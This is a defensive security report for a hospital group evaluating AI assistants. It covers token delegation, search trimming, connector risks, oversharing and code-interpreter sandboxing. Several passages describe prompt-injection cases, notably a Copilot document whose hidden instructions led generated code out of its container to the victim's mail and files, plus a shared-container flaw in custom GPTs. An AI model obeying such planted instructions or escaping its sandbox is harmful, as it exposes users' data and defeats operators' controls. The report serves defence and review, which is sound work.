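An assistant consists of several services that call one another, and each call needs a token. The on-behalf-of flow lets a service in the middle obtain a token that still represents the user. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard by which programs get limited access to data without handling the user's password. In the form Microsoft documents for developers, the flow would handle the ward manager's question about complaints like this:

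1. The manager signs in to an office program, which receives token A from Entra ID. Token A has an audience, the one service that should accept it. Here that is the assistant's service.
2. The office program sends the question and token A to the assistant's service.
3. The assistant's service proves its own identity to Entra ID with a secret or a certificate. It presents token A and asks for access to Microsoft Graph.
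4. Entra ID checks the service's credential and token A. If both are valid, it issues token B, which represents the manager and has Graph as its audience.
5. The assistant's service sends its search to Graph with token B, and Graph returns only what the manager may open.

The audience check stops a service from exchanging a token meant for another service. Someone who steals token A cannot exchange it without the service's own secret. Token B carries delegated scopes and never application roles, so the exchange cannot give the manager's request more permissions than the manager has.

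Entra ID can also refuse to issue token B, for example when Graph requires a second proof of identity that the manager has not given. The service must then pass that requirement back to the office program so the manager can respond. In Microsoft's sample exchange, token B lasts 3,269 seconds, or about 54 minutes.

The flow works only for users. A service acting as itself has to use another method, client credentials. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in services, warns that this method loses the user's context and that the receiving service can identify only the calling program. The simplest question to ask a vendor is therefore which method its search uses.

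#### The general form

Microsoft's flow closely resembles part of OAuth token exchange but is not the same, according to the developer's guide *ASP.NET Core delegated Microsoft OBO access token management (Entra only)* (damienbod, 2025). *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), also known as RFC 8693, defines the standard. A program sends an authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user, and may add an actor token, which represents the program. It can also name the target service and the scopes it wants. In the standard's worked example, the token the server issues is valid for one minute at one backend service.

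The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the receiving service cannot tell the program from the user, from delegation, where the token identifies both. If someone at the hospital group later asks who opened a complaint file, an impersonation token identifies only the ward manager, while a delegation token also shows that the assistant opened it. The authorisation server decides which kind to issue.

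There is no settled way to record that an agent is acting for a person. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, that existing specifications supply the building blocks but represent this relationship inconsistently. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, an agent can now have its own identity and use the on-behalf-of flow, but it cannot start the sign-in itself and must receive a user's token from another program.

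Under the standard, a token that covers several scopes and several services grants every combination of them. If an assistant needs to read mail and write files, and requests "read" and "write" for both services in one token, it can also write mail and read files. It needs a separate token for each service to avoid this. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the user's token and the assistant's, so cancelling the first does not necessarily cancel the second.

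### The confused deputy

A program that serves many users under its own identity can do things for them that they have no permission to do themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff had given it the right to write files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the notes over the billing records.

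According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to keep them apart. The code that saved the notes was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra right. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved the problem, because users had legitimate reasons to name files in other folders and the billing file was not the only sensitive one.

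An assistant that searches under an application permission is exposed to the confused deputy problem, because it can fetch files that the user may not read. The service's programmers must therefore check the user's rights on every route to a file, including search, summaries and direct links.

Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each action. The on-behalf-of flow is similar, since a request with token B carries only the user's authority. Hardy thought this kind of fix became unmanageable as the number of authorities grew. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. An assistant that held only a capability for one spreadsheet could open nothing else. This approach suits tasks whose inputs are known in advance better than open-ended questions.

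The on-behalf-of flow also does not stop hidden instructions in a document from leading the assistant to misuse rights that the user has.

### Security trimming in search

To answer a question, an assistant searches an index that covers many files the user isn't allowed to open. Security trimming removes those files from the results. The search service can do this before ranking the matches, after ranking them, or both.

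To filter before the search, the service adds the user's identity and groups to the query, and the engine considers only documents whose stored access list includes one of them. This is fast and keeps forbidden text out of the results. But the engine relies on a copy of the access rules. If the copy is out of date or a programmer leaves the filter out of one type of query, nothing else catches the mistake.

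With filtering after the search, the engine ranks everything, and the service then checks with the source whether the user may open each match. This applies the current rules but can leave too few results. Suppose the ward manager can open 3% of the group's files, and the engine returns its ten best matches. If permission were unrelated to relevance, the chance that all ten are forbidden would be 0.97^10, or about 74%, and the engine would have to fetch about 330 matches to find ten that the manager may read. Real searches do better because people mostly ask about subjects on which they have files. Programmers may fill the gap by showing the titles of forbidden matches, but the titles can reveal sensitive information.

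Combining stored rules with live checks covers most of these weaknesses. The stored rules narrow the search, and a live check removes any file the user has lost access to since the last update. A file the user has just gained access to may stay hidden for a while, which is inconvenient but safe. With ten results per answer and 80,000 prompts a day, the hospital group's staff would trigger 800,000 live checks daily, which gives a vendor a reason to leave the checks out.

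Microsoft promises that Copilot's semantic index, which finds text by meaning as well as by matching words, stays within the user's access boundary. Microsoft does not describe the order of the checks. A reviewer can learn something about that order with two test accounts, by withdrawing one account's access to a planted file and immediately using that account to ask the assistant about the file's contents.

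### Live and synced connectors

Trimming is harder when the files are stored in a different company's service, as when a hospital group connects ChatGPT Enterprise to SharePoint. The choice between a live and a synced connector then largely determines which service checks the user's rights.

| | Live connector | Synced connector |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | At the source, though the assistant's operator receives whatever each query returns | At the source and in a copy that the operator holds |
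| Usual permission | Delegated | Application |
| Who checks the user's rights | The source, such as SharePoint | The operator, using copied access rules |
| Which rules apply | Those in force at the moment of the query | Those in force at the last sync |
| Reach of a stolen credential | What the connected users can open | Usually everything the connector may copy |
| Typical weakness | File names and extracts leave the tenant with each query | A withdrawn right keeps working until the next sync |

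OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes an app that uses delegated permissions. Administrators can also limit it to listed sites and exclude files with certain sensitivity labels. OpenAI enforces the site list itself, so if its check fails, the app can reach any site the user can.

The synced version instead appeared to use application permissions to read all sites and files, and it also read the directory of users and groups, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025). OpenAI says that most of the permissions for its synced Microsoft Teams app are application permissions. The app copies messages in the background and, after the first sync, keeps them and the permission data up to date.

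A synced connector also has to match each ChatGPT user to an account in the directory. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that a user's sign-in name in Microsoft 365 can differ from their main email address, so the identifiers in the two systems may not match. If the hospital group reissued a former finance director's address to a new clerk, an incorrect match could give the clerk the director's files. In October 2025 OpenAI stored all synced data in the United States, which could rule the connector out for a European hospital.

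Microsoft has the same problem when it does the copying. Its Copilot connectors index content from outside sources, and Microsoft warns that an administrator who sets access to "Everyone" by mistake can expose sensitive content. In Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, this can happen without a mistake in the connector. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* explains that a document with no access restrictions in Google Drive or SharePoint becomes visible in search to everyone who uses Rovo on that site. A file that people could open only if they knew about it now appears whenever someone asks a related question.

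#### Microsoft's tests of its rivals

Microsoft compared Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise in a white paper that urges customers to prefer its own product. The testers gave each assistant a link to the same SharePoint file and asked for a summary, changing the protection on the file each time. These are some of the results, as of 18 May 2026:

| Protection on the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
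|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Confidentiality label, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Label that encrypts the file; user has access | Read it | Could not decrypt | Could not decrypt | Could not decrypt |
| Encrypting label, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Could not decrypt | Could not decrypt | Decrypted a preview |
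| Site restricted to certain groups; user is outside them | Refused | Refused | Refused | Summarised search metadata |

Microsoft chose the test conditions, and its white paper does not report how often the testers repeated each prompt. All four assistants refused a file that the user could not open. Administrators write the policy in the second row specifically to keep Copilot away from files, so it is unsurprising that other companies' products did not apply it. OpenAI's label exclusions serve a similar purpose, but Microsoft does not mention whether the testers had switched them on. The Gemini results also come from a competitor, so a customer considering Gemini should check them against Google's documentation or repeat the tests.

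The finding still matters to a customer who has written such a policy and assumes it covers every assistant. At the hospital group, a manager who connected ChatGPT to SharePoint could get a summary of a board paper that Copilot refuses to read. Labels that encrypt protected files better, but they also stopped the other assistants from using those files, even for people entitled to read them. Encryption was less reliable when the file was already open in Excel, where Microsoft found that add-ins for ChatGPT and Claude summarised a file whose label forbade extracting its content.

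Claude's answer about the restricted site is a trimming failure. Claude could not open the file, but the search had returned enough for Claude to describe it. Microsoft's table lists synced connectors only for ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that Claude queried SharePoint live. If so, Microsoft's search interface probably returned the details, and both companies had something to fix.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

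A connector's operator has to store credentials for its customers, and anyone who steals those credentials can bypass the assistant entirely. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many of them had linked Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

The Record's *Salesloft* reports that, according to the security firm Mandiant, which investigated, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, from March to June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data, and searched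 it for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims.

The boundary around Drift's stored tokens failed. Salesforce's access controls worked as designed, since the requests arrived with valid credentials. Such tokens are valuable partly because they last. Microsoft explains that a program granted offline access receives long-lived refresh tokens, which it can use to keep getting new access tokens after the user has stopped using it.

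How much each victim lost depended on what its token could reach. The Salesforce credential of the network security company Cloudflare gave access to its customer support cases, and the thief took their text in just over three minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in that text, which customers had pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Drift's email connection gave much narrower access. The thief used it to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Larsen and colleagues found that only accounts specifically connected to Drift were exposed.

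Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned of its exposure three days later and told its customers on 2 September. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital group's choice of connector. Suppose for simplicity that 60,000 of its files are open to all 8,000 staff and that each of the other 1.94 million is open to only one person, or about 243 files per person. If 500 staff use a live connector, a thief who steals all their tokens can reach 60,000 + 500 × 243, or about 181,000 files. A thief who steals the credential of a synced connector with an application permission can reach all 2 million. The live connector's advantage shrinks as more staff connect, and disappears once they all have. By then the number of tokens in the vendor's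 store matters more than their type, and the group should ask how the vendor protects them and how long they last.

### Oversharing

Even if every control described so far works perfectly, a porter may still read about a disciplinary hearing because someone in human resources saved the notes in a folder open to all staff. This is called oversharing, where access follows the rules but is wider than anyone intended. Often nobody notices for years, because people rarely stumble on a file they do not know about. An assistant, however, searches everything its user can open, including forgotten folders.

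If 3% of the hospital group's 2 million files are open to all staff, that is 60,000 files. On the simplified assumption above, one account can read those plus its own 243, so more than 99% of the files it can read are open to everyone. If the group cuts the open share to 0.5%, the common files fall to 10,000 and one account can read about 10,250. Every account, including any whose password an attacker has stolen, can then read 83% fewer files. A person who opened one file a minute would need 1,000 hours to look through 60,000 files, but the assistant can search them all in response to one question.

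The share of open files is a crude measure because most of them are harmless. Suppose 600 of the 60,000 contain something sensitive. If the group closed files at random until 10,000 were left open, about 100 sensitive ones would be among them. If it started with personnel, finance and patient records, it could close nearly all 600 and leave harmless files open.

The 3% is an assumption, and the hospital group should replace it by checking a random sample of 1,000 of its files. If 30 were open to all staff, the true share would probably be between 1.9% and 4.1%, or roughly 39,000 to 81,000 files. The program that draws the sample needs an application permission, since no ordinary user can see every file, and an administrator should remove that permission afterwards. A simpler check is to create a test account that belongs to no department and ask the assistant for salaries, passwords and disciplinary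 letters. Anything it finds is probably available to all staff.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Site review.** The first step is to find sites that seem to be open too widely and ask their owners whether they should be. If the 60,000 files are spread over 300 sites and each site takes half an hour, the review will take 150 hours of the owners' time. Reviewing the 50 most sensitive sites first would take 25 hours. Owners are often the wrong people to ask, since some have left and others don't know what their predecessors stored. The review also needs repeating, because staff keep sharing files.

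While the review is under way, an administrator can hide the worst sites from Copilot with SharePoint's Restricted Content Discovery. The feature is quick to apply and needs no decisions about individual files. Every tenant with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences has it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

Hiding a site is only a stopgap, because it leaves the permissions as they were. Anyone with a link can still open the file. In Microsoft's tests, Copilot still found files on a hidden site if the user had recently worked with them, and still worked on any file the user had open. The rival assistants also found hidden files only if the user had recently used them. Staff with a legitimate reason to search those sites now get worse answers.

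**Sensitivity labels.** A label marks a file or email as, for example, Confidential, and other controls act on that label. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy in Purview can keep Copilot from processing items with the label. The label can also encrypt the file, and Copilot then follows the encryption's usage rights.

At 100 files an hour, staff would need 20,000 hours to label 2 million files, so the group would have to rely on automatic labelling and defaults, and check samples for errors. Files that are missing a label also lose its protection. In Microsoft's tests, Copilot read an unlabelled file that contained the kinds of sensitive data that DLP policies look for. Even when a label is correct, staff may take a missing answer to mean that no document exists. In a 2026 notice, Microsoft announced a standard message that tells Copilot users when a policy has restricted some content.

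**Narrower groups.** The lasting remedy is to replace "all staff" with groups that match people's work, such as the managers of one ward. Unlike labels and hidden sites, this changes what a person can open with or without an assistant. SharePoint can also restrict a whole site to named groups, regardless of the permissions on its files.

Groups need constant maintenance. If a fifth of the 8,000 staff change jobs or leave each year, someone has to process 1,600 changes, or about 31 a week. A nurse who covers an unfamiliar ward at night may be locked out of a file they urgently need. A hospital therefore needs a fast way to grant temporary access, which costs more to run than a folder that everyone can open.

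This order puts the quick steps first, because narrowing the groups could take the hospital group a year or more. A hospital group about to switch on an assistant should at least hide its most sensitive sites beforehand.

### The Copilot label error of early 2026

Labels also work only if Microsoft's code checks them every time. In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even where a customer's DLP policy should have prevented it. In notice CW1226324, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that other folders appeared to be unaffected and that customers first complained on 21 January.

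Microsoft issued the notice on 3 February, 13 days later. The Stack, a technology news site that saw the log of alerts, reports that the company had begun to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" but did not mention that it was bypassing a security policy, which may be why the press did not report the problem for two weeks. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining servers.

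Microsoft said the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is true of the users' permissions, since the users had written the emails themselves. But the customers had asked for a stricter limit that kept these messages out of the assistant altogether. Microsoft also said its data protection policies "remained intact", although a policy that should have blocked the emails had not done so.

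TechInformed notes that Microsoft did not disclose in its public notices how many customers or emails the error affected, or when it began. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints. Microsoft did not respond when The Stack asked whether any sensitive information had leaked within customers' organisations.

Tony Redmond, who runs Office 365 for IT Pros, called the error embarrassing and said the Sent Items folder is an obvious place to test such a policy. After the fix arrived, he tested the policy with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The hospital group could run a similar test every week, with a labelled message in each mail folder and a labelled file in each type of storage. Because this error affected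 whole folders, a weekly test would probably have found it within days, without waiting for Microsoft's notice.

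## Judging how strongly the code interpreter is isolated

Suppose the ward manager asks Copilot to chart last month's complaints by ward. The model writes a short program, and the service runs it before anyone reads it. Hidden text in one of the complaints could have influenced what the program does. A reviewer should therefore assume that an attacker wrote the program and work out what it could reach.

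### Where the boundary lies

In spring 2023, early users of ChatGPT's code interpreter thought they had found holes in its security. The model told them that it could read only one folder and could not run system commands, but when they rephrased the request, it read other folders and ran the commands. An OpenAI developer who had worked on the feature replied that OpenAI had never intended the Python interpreter or the model's refusals as security boundaries. Users could look around inside the machine much as they could on a rented server, and OpenAI kept nothing private there. Some of the model's rules existed only to stop it from breaking its own workspace.

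The strength of the isolation depends on the barrier between the sandbox and the machine that runs it (the host), who else uses the same sandbox, and which files and credentials the service puts inside. A reviewer cannot judge it by whether the assistant can be persuaded to list system files, because listing them is not an escape and a refusal is not evidence of containment.

### Ordinary containers

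The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. Programs request files, memory and network connections from it through system calls. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of code, according to an engineer's blog post, *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026). A bug in the code behind any one of them may let a program take over the machine.

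An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, is a group of isolated processes that run on the host's kernel. Linux shows these processes only their own files, processes and network connections, and limits how much memory and processor time they can use. Docker also blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default. Untrusted code can still make about 300 others directly to the kernel, which every container on the machine shares, so one exploitable bug in the kernel code that handles them is enough for an escape.

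An escape may not need a kernel bug. The program that sets up containers, usually runc, has to handle the host's files while doing so, and mistakes there have allowed escapes. A runc flaw from January 2024 gave containers access to the host's files, and three more in 2025 let them write to protected parts of the host. Some operators also weaken containers by starting them in "privileged" mode to get one feature, which removes the call filter and most other restrictions.

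Containers remain popular because they start about as fast as any other program and do not require the host to set aside memory for a second kernel.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox that began at Google, puts a second kernel between the untrusted code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and imitates Linux. When code in the sandbox asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and makes no call to the host. By shayon.dev's count, the Sentry handles around 200 Linux calls itself and makes only about 70 different calls to the host.

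An attacker has to find a bug in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel, reachable through the few calls that the Sentry may make. gVisor's developers point out that the Sentry shares no code with the host kernel and is written in Go, a language that prevents the most common class of memory errors. They also acknowledge that gVisor does not stop attacks that read data through side effects of the processor (the Spectre family), or attacks on flaws in the software that launches the sandbox. gVisor also does not protect anything the operator has put inside the sandbox.

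gVisor does not boot a full operating system, and it can take memory from the host and give it back while running. It is slower than a container, because the Sentry has to intercept every system call. Programs that read and write a lot of data slow down most.

Some programs may also fail in gVisor because it supports only the parts of Linux that its developers have rewritten. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 software tasks. The containers passed 86.78%, while gVisor passed 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found. The final difference of 0.13 points, or about 97 tasks, is probably not meaningful, since some of the tests fail at random. A vendor with an older version of gVisor may still have the problems that caused the initial shortfall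 of about 1,190 tasks.

The comparison appears on gVisor's own site, and Tencent had already chosen gVisor, so neither party was neutral. Most of the tasks were repairs to software projects, which use far more of Linux than a script that totals a spreadsheet does, so if anything the results understate gVisor's compatibility in an office assistant. Compatibility is therefore a weak reason for a vendor to run an assistant's code in plain containers.

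### Virtual machines

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware separates from the host. System calls from the untrusted code go to this guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug there controls only the guest. To escape, the attacker must also compromise the hypervisor, which manages the virtualisation hardware, or the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that imitates the guest's disk and network card. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, argues for microVMs on this basis. It notes that Amazon runs its Lambda service on its Firecracker microVMs, and that E2B and Vercel, which sell sandboxes for AI agents, also use microVMs. In Azure, Microsoft uses its own hypervisor, Hyper-V.

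The hypervisor and the monitor are far smaller than the rest of the kernel, but they can still fail. In October 2026 a Linux kernel flaw let a guest read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Researchers ran code on the host only in lab tests. Even read access may be serious in a shared service, because the host's memory can hold other customers' data.

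MicroVMs boot in milliseconds, and an operator can shorten the wait further by restoring copies from the saved state of one that is already booted with the usual software installed. Memory use is the larger drawback. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested three microVM products. By default, two gave each guest about half a gigabyte, and the third gave it 19 gigabytes. If 5% of the hospital group's staff ran code at once, their 400 guests would need up to 200 gigabytes at half a gigabyte each.

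Another reason for the cost, according to Tan and colleagues, is that microVMs have to run on physical servers, whereas gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, which made it much cheaper for Tencent.

### WebAssembly in the browser

An assistant can also run the model's code in the browser on the user's own computer, using WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers run in a closed environment. The code makes no system calls and can use only the functions that the web page provides, so it cannot read files unless one of those functions allows it. To escape, an attacker needs a bug in the software that runs WebAssembly and, in a modern browser, usually a second bug to get out of the browser's own sandbox.

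WebAssembly starts very quickly and needs little memory. Its weakness has been language support, and a post on shayon.dev at first described it as unsuitable for arbitrary Python. A correction added six days later noted that Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, already runs widely used data-analysis packages such as pandas and NumPy. The browser has to download Pyodide and these packages first, and an old ward computer may be unable to handle a large spreadsheet.

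This design removes the risk to other tenants, because they do not share the machine. The customer bears the risk instead, since escaped code would run on a laptop inside the hospital's network. Code that can use the page's network functions may also be able to send data out without escaping the sandbox.

### Counting the calls that reach the host

Articles on sandboxes often compare designs by how many system calls reach the host, usually without explaining the figures. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured these counts for five products, which they installed with default settings on one rented server. In each, they ran a trivial command 100 times, followed by 100 runs of a Python script that loads pandas and NumPy, much as an assistant's script would. They recorded every distinct system call that the process between the sandbox and the host kernel made.

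| Product and engine | Design | Different host calls (trivial command / Python script) | Calls its filter allows | Checks that revealed host details (of 28) | Flaws published in two years (possible escapes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 5 / 8 | Filter present, size unknown | 1 | 2 (1) |
| E2B, Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 / 13 | 55 | 0 | 2 (2) |
| Microsandbox, libkrun | MicroVM | 22 / 25 | No filter | 0 | 0 |
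| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 / 41 | 84 | 2 | 3 (0) |
| Daytona, runc | Container | 57 / 62 | No filter | 10 | 4 (4) |

The first set of numbers describes harmless programs, but an attacker would look for system calls that those programs never make. The number of calls the filter allows is therefore the better measure, where there is a filter. Daytona has no filter because it starts its containers in privileged mode. Docker's default filter would have left 361 calls open by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count, compared with shayon.dev's rough figure of 300. Counting also treats all calls alike, although one call, ioctl, can reach the code of many device drivers.

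Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked which of 14 risky kernel features, most of them known from past attacks, the sandboxed code could reach. gVisor exposed 5, E2B 7, Microsandbox and Daytona 11 each, and Arrakis 12. Arrakis, a microVM, did worse than Daytona, a container, partly because its default settings let guest code create its own virtual machines. The comparison is unfair to microVMs, though, because most kernel requests from a microVM go to the guest's own kernel, where a successful attack gains much less than it would in a container.

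The last column covers the 24 months to 20 May 2026. All four runc flaws could let code out of a container. Firecracker's two flaws and one of Cloud Hypervisor's also breached the host boundary or could have. All three became public in 2026, so escapes from microVMs are no longer purely theoretical. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give libkrun no credit for its clean record, because its developers run no automated bug search and no academic has studied it. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, and containers are exposed to any that an ordinary program can trigger.

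Fixes also have to reach the product. The engines' developers released nearly every fix on the day they announced the flaw, but Arrakis had not updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days. E2B's default engine version for self-hosting customers was 399 days old, and outsiders could not tell which version its cloud service ran. A vendor should be able to give the engine's name, its version and the date it was last updated.

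The study leaves a large gap for the hospital group because it considers an organisation that runs untrusted code on its own machines. It omits attacks by one tenant on another and side-channel attacks on the processor, and a cloud assistant's customers have to worry about both. They should first ask whether two tenants' code ever runs on the same kernel. If it does, and only a container separates them, a single bug can expose one tenant to the other. gVisor or a microVM makes that much harder. A container is also reasonable if each tenant has its own virtual machine, because code that escapes the container can then reach only that tenant's data.

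### What shares a session, and for how long

A sandbox that lets no code escape can still expose a person's files to the wrong program if the service reuses it. Suppose the ward manager uploads a spreadsheet of patients' names at nine o'clock, then at eleven starts a new conversation about a supplier's brochure that contains hidden instructions. If the service keeps one sandbox per user, a program that runs at eleven can read the spreadsheet. Keeping one sandbox per conversation prevents this, unless the manager uploads the brochure to the first conversation.

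A new sandbox for every run is stricter still, but by less than it seems, because the service has to copy the spreadsheet in again each time the manager asks a follow-up question. A fresh sandbox does reliably remove everything else, such as a program left running in the background or a library that an earlier script altered.

Using a new machine for every run also costs more. Chu (2024) reported in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* that Microsoft Copilot used over 400,000 sandbox sessions a day, or about five a second. If each session ran code five times, a new machine for every run would mean 2 million starts a day, or 23 a second. Operators can achieve that rate by starting machines from saved copies of a running one, but the volume gives them a reason to reuse sandboxes.

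ChatGPT's custom GPTs show how a choice of session can create a security flaw. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files, often for public use. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how all the GPTs one person used shared a single container. If the manager analysed a spreadsheet in ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the spreadsheet. Other GPTs could also access a private GPT's confidential reference files, which were in the shared container once that GPT had used the code interpreter. Users could not reset the container and did not know when it would expire.

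The boundary between programs from different makers running for the same user failed, but no one escaped from the sandbox, and each user's container remained closed to other users. The OpenAI developer had mentioned the shared disk in 2023 and saw no security problem in it. That was reasonable while everything in the container belonged to one user's own conversations, but custom GPTs let other people's instructions into it. Tymshare's compiler likewise became dangerous only when staff gave it an extra right.

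Embrace The Red reported the flaw in early November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer later questions about progress. The blog published its account more than 90 days after the report. By then OpenAI had switched the code interpreter off by default in new GPTs, but it did not fix the sharing itself until May 2024.

Credentials in the sandbox are a greater danger than leftover files. Azure's custom sessions, which customers can use to build their own agents, can hold a managed identity, an account that lets a program sign in to other Azure services without a password. Chu presents this as an option for advanced cases. Any code in such a session, including code written in response to hidden instructions, may be able to use that account without escaping the sandbox. If the hospital group builds its own agent, a separate program should hold the identity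 and fetch the data.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot's code interpreter

Microsoft's documentation, as of 19 April 2026, describes a strict design. Microsoft runs the code in isolated virtual machines in Azure, separating each session from other sessions and from Copilot's main services. Every run starts with a fresh virtual machine, which the system later destroys without keeping any data. The machines allow no traffic in or out. Microsoft also scans the code for malicious patterns as it runs and ends the session if it finds any.

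It is unclear whether a machine lasts for one run or a whole session. Microsoft says that each run gets a new machine, but also that the system destroys the machine "after the session ends", and a session could include several runs. In November 2024 Chu, who works at Microsoft, wrote that each conversation had its own session behind Hyper-V. Microsoft may have tightened the design since then, or the two descriptions may use "session" differently.

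#### CVE-2026-32193

In February 2026 Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data security company Rubrik, found a way out of this sandbox. If a victim gave Copilot a document containing hidden instructions, the code that Copilot then ran could leave its container and take control of the machine hosting it. Ori Lahav, who led the research, said that no other tenant's code was on that machine.

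The barrier between the container and its host had therefore failed, but nothing Rubrik or Microsoft has published shows that the barrier between tenants failed. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), some containers could reach a service on the host that was not meant for outside use, without signing in. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. AKS is Azure's system for running large numbers of containers, and its customers use it for many other purposes.

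The escape mattered mainly because it led to the victim's mail and files. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026), a Japanese account of a Rubrik press briefing, describes a demonstration in which the attacker asked the victim's Copilot for every document that contained passwords and got an answer. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document. Although the sandbox had no internet connection of its own, the machine it ran on did.

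In SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026), Joe Hladik, who heads Rubrik Zero Labs, suggested a larger reach, with control over perhaps thousands of users' files in a tenant. Rubrik's own write-up describes only a path to "the victim's Microsoft 365 data", which fits what Copilot can do, since it searches with its user's permissions. If the ward manager had opened such a document, the attacker could have reached the 60,000 files that the manager can read.

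#### Microsoft's response

Hladik said that Microsoft had patched the flaw by mid-March, while Head Topics reports that Microsoft finished the repair on its servers in April. Both could be right if the fix reached the servers in stages. Microsoft paid Rubrik a $48,000 reward, and Copilot's customers did not have to do anything.

MITRE's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public register, shows that Microsoft reserved a number for it on 11 March and published the details on 9 June. Neither the entry nor the advisory mentions Copilot, so an administrator at the hospital group who was watching for Copilot notices would have had no reason to read either one until Lahav presented the research at the Black Hat security conference in August. That was about five months after the first reported date for the fix.

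Microsoft's advisory records no exploitation, and neither does the assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a day later. Customers can do little to confirm this, because the attack showed the victim nothing unusual.

Microsoft's documentation promises that no traffic enters or leaves the virtual machines, but in February the machine underneath the container had a connection, even though the container itself did not. Microsoft may have cut that connection as part of the repair, but the advisory does not mention it. The April text came after the earlier of the two reported repair dates and does not mention the flaw. A reviewer should compare it with the current page and ask Microsoft what enforces the rule and where. The answer matters because Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports a second way around the sandbox's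 network limits (CVE-2026-78501, severity 8.6), which Microsoft patched on 17 September.

Lahav told the Tokyo briefing that the escape was possible because the sandbox exposed more than it needed to. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried to measure this exposure, but a count of system calls would have missed the service that failed in Copilot's case, because it was on the host and answered over the network. A reviewer should ask which services a sandbox can contact as well as what type of sandbox it is.

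### What a customer can test from inside

The hospital group can't try to break out of Microsoft's sandbox without permission, but it can learn a lot by running harmless scripts in its own sessions. It should ask for each script's raw output, because a model may make up an answer without running anything.

The easiest test checks whether a saved file persists. The reviewer has the assistant save, outside the uploads folder, a file containing an invented phrase, then asks for it separately in the next message, in a new conversation, and through a different agent. If the file turns up in the new conversation, the service keeps one sandbox per user. If it turns up only in the next message, either the sandbox lasts for the whole conversation or the service copies files back in.

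The machine's uptime (the time since it started) can help separate these two explanations. The reviewer waits ten minutes between runs and has the second script print the uptime. If it is under ten minutes, the machine is probably new. A longer uptime proves little, since a machine restored from a saved copy may report the original's uptime.

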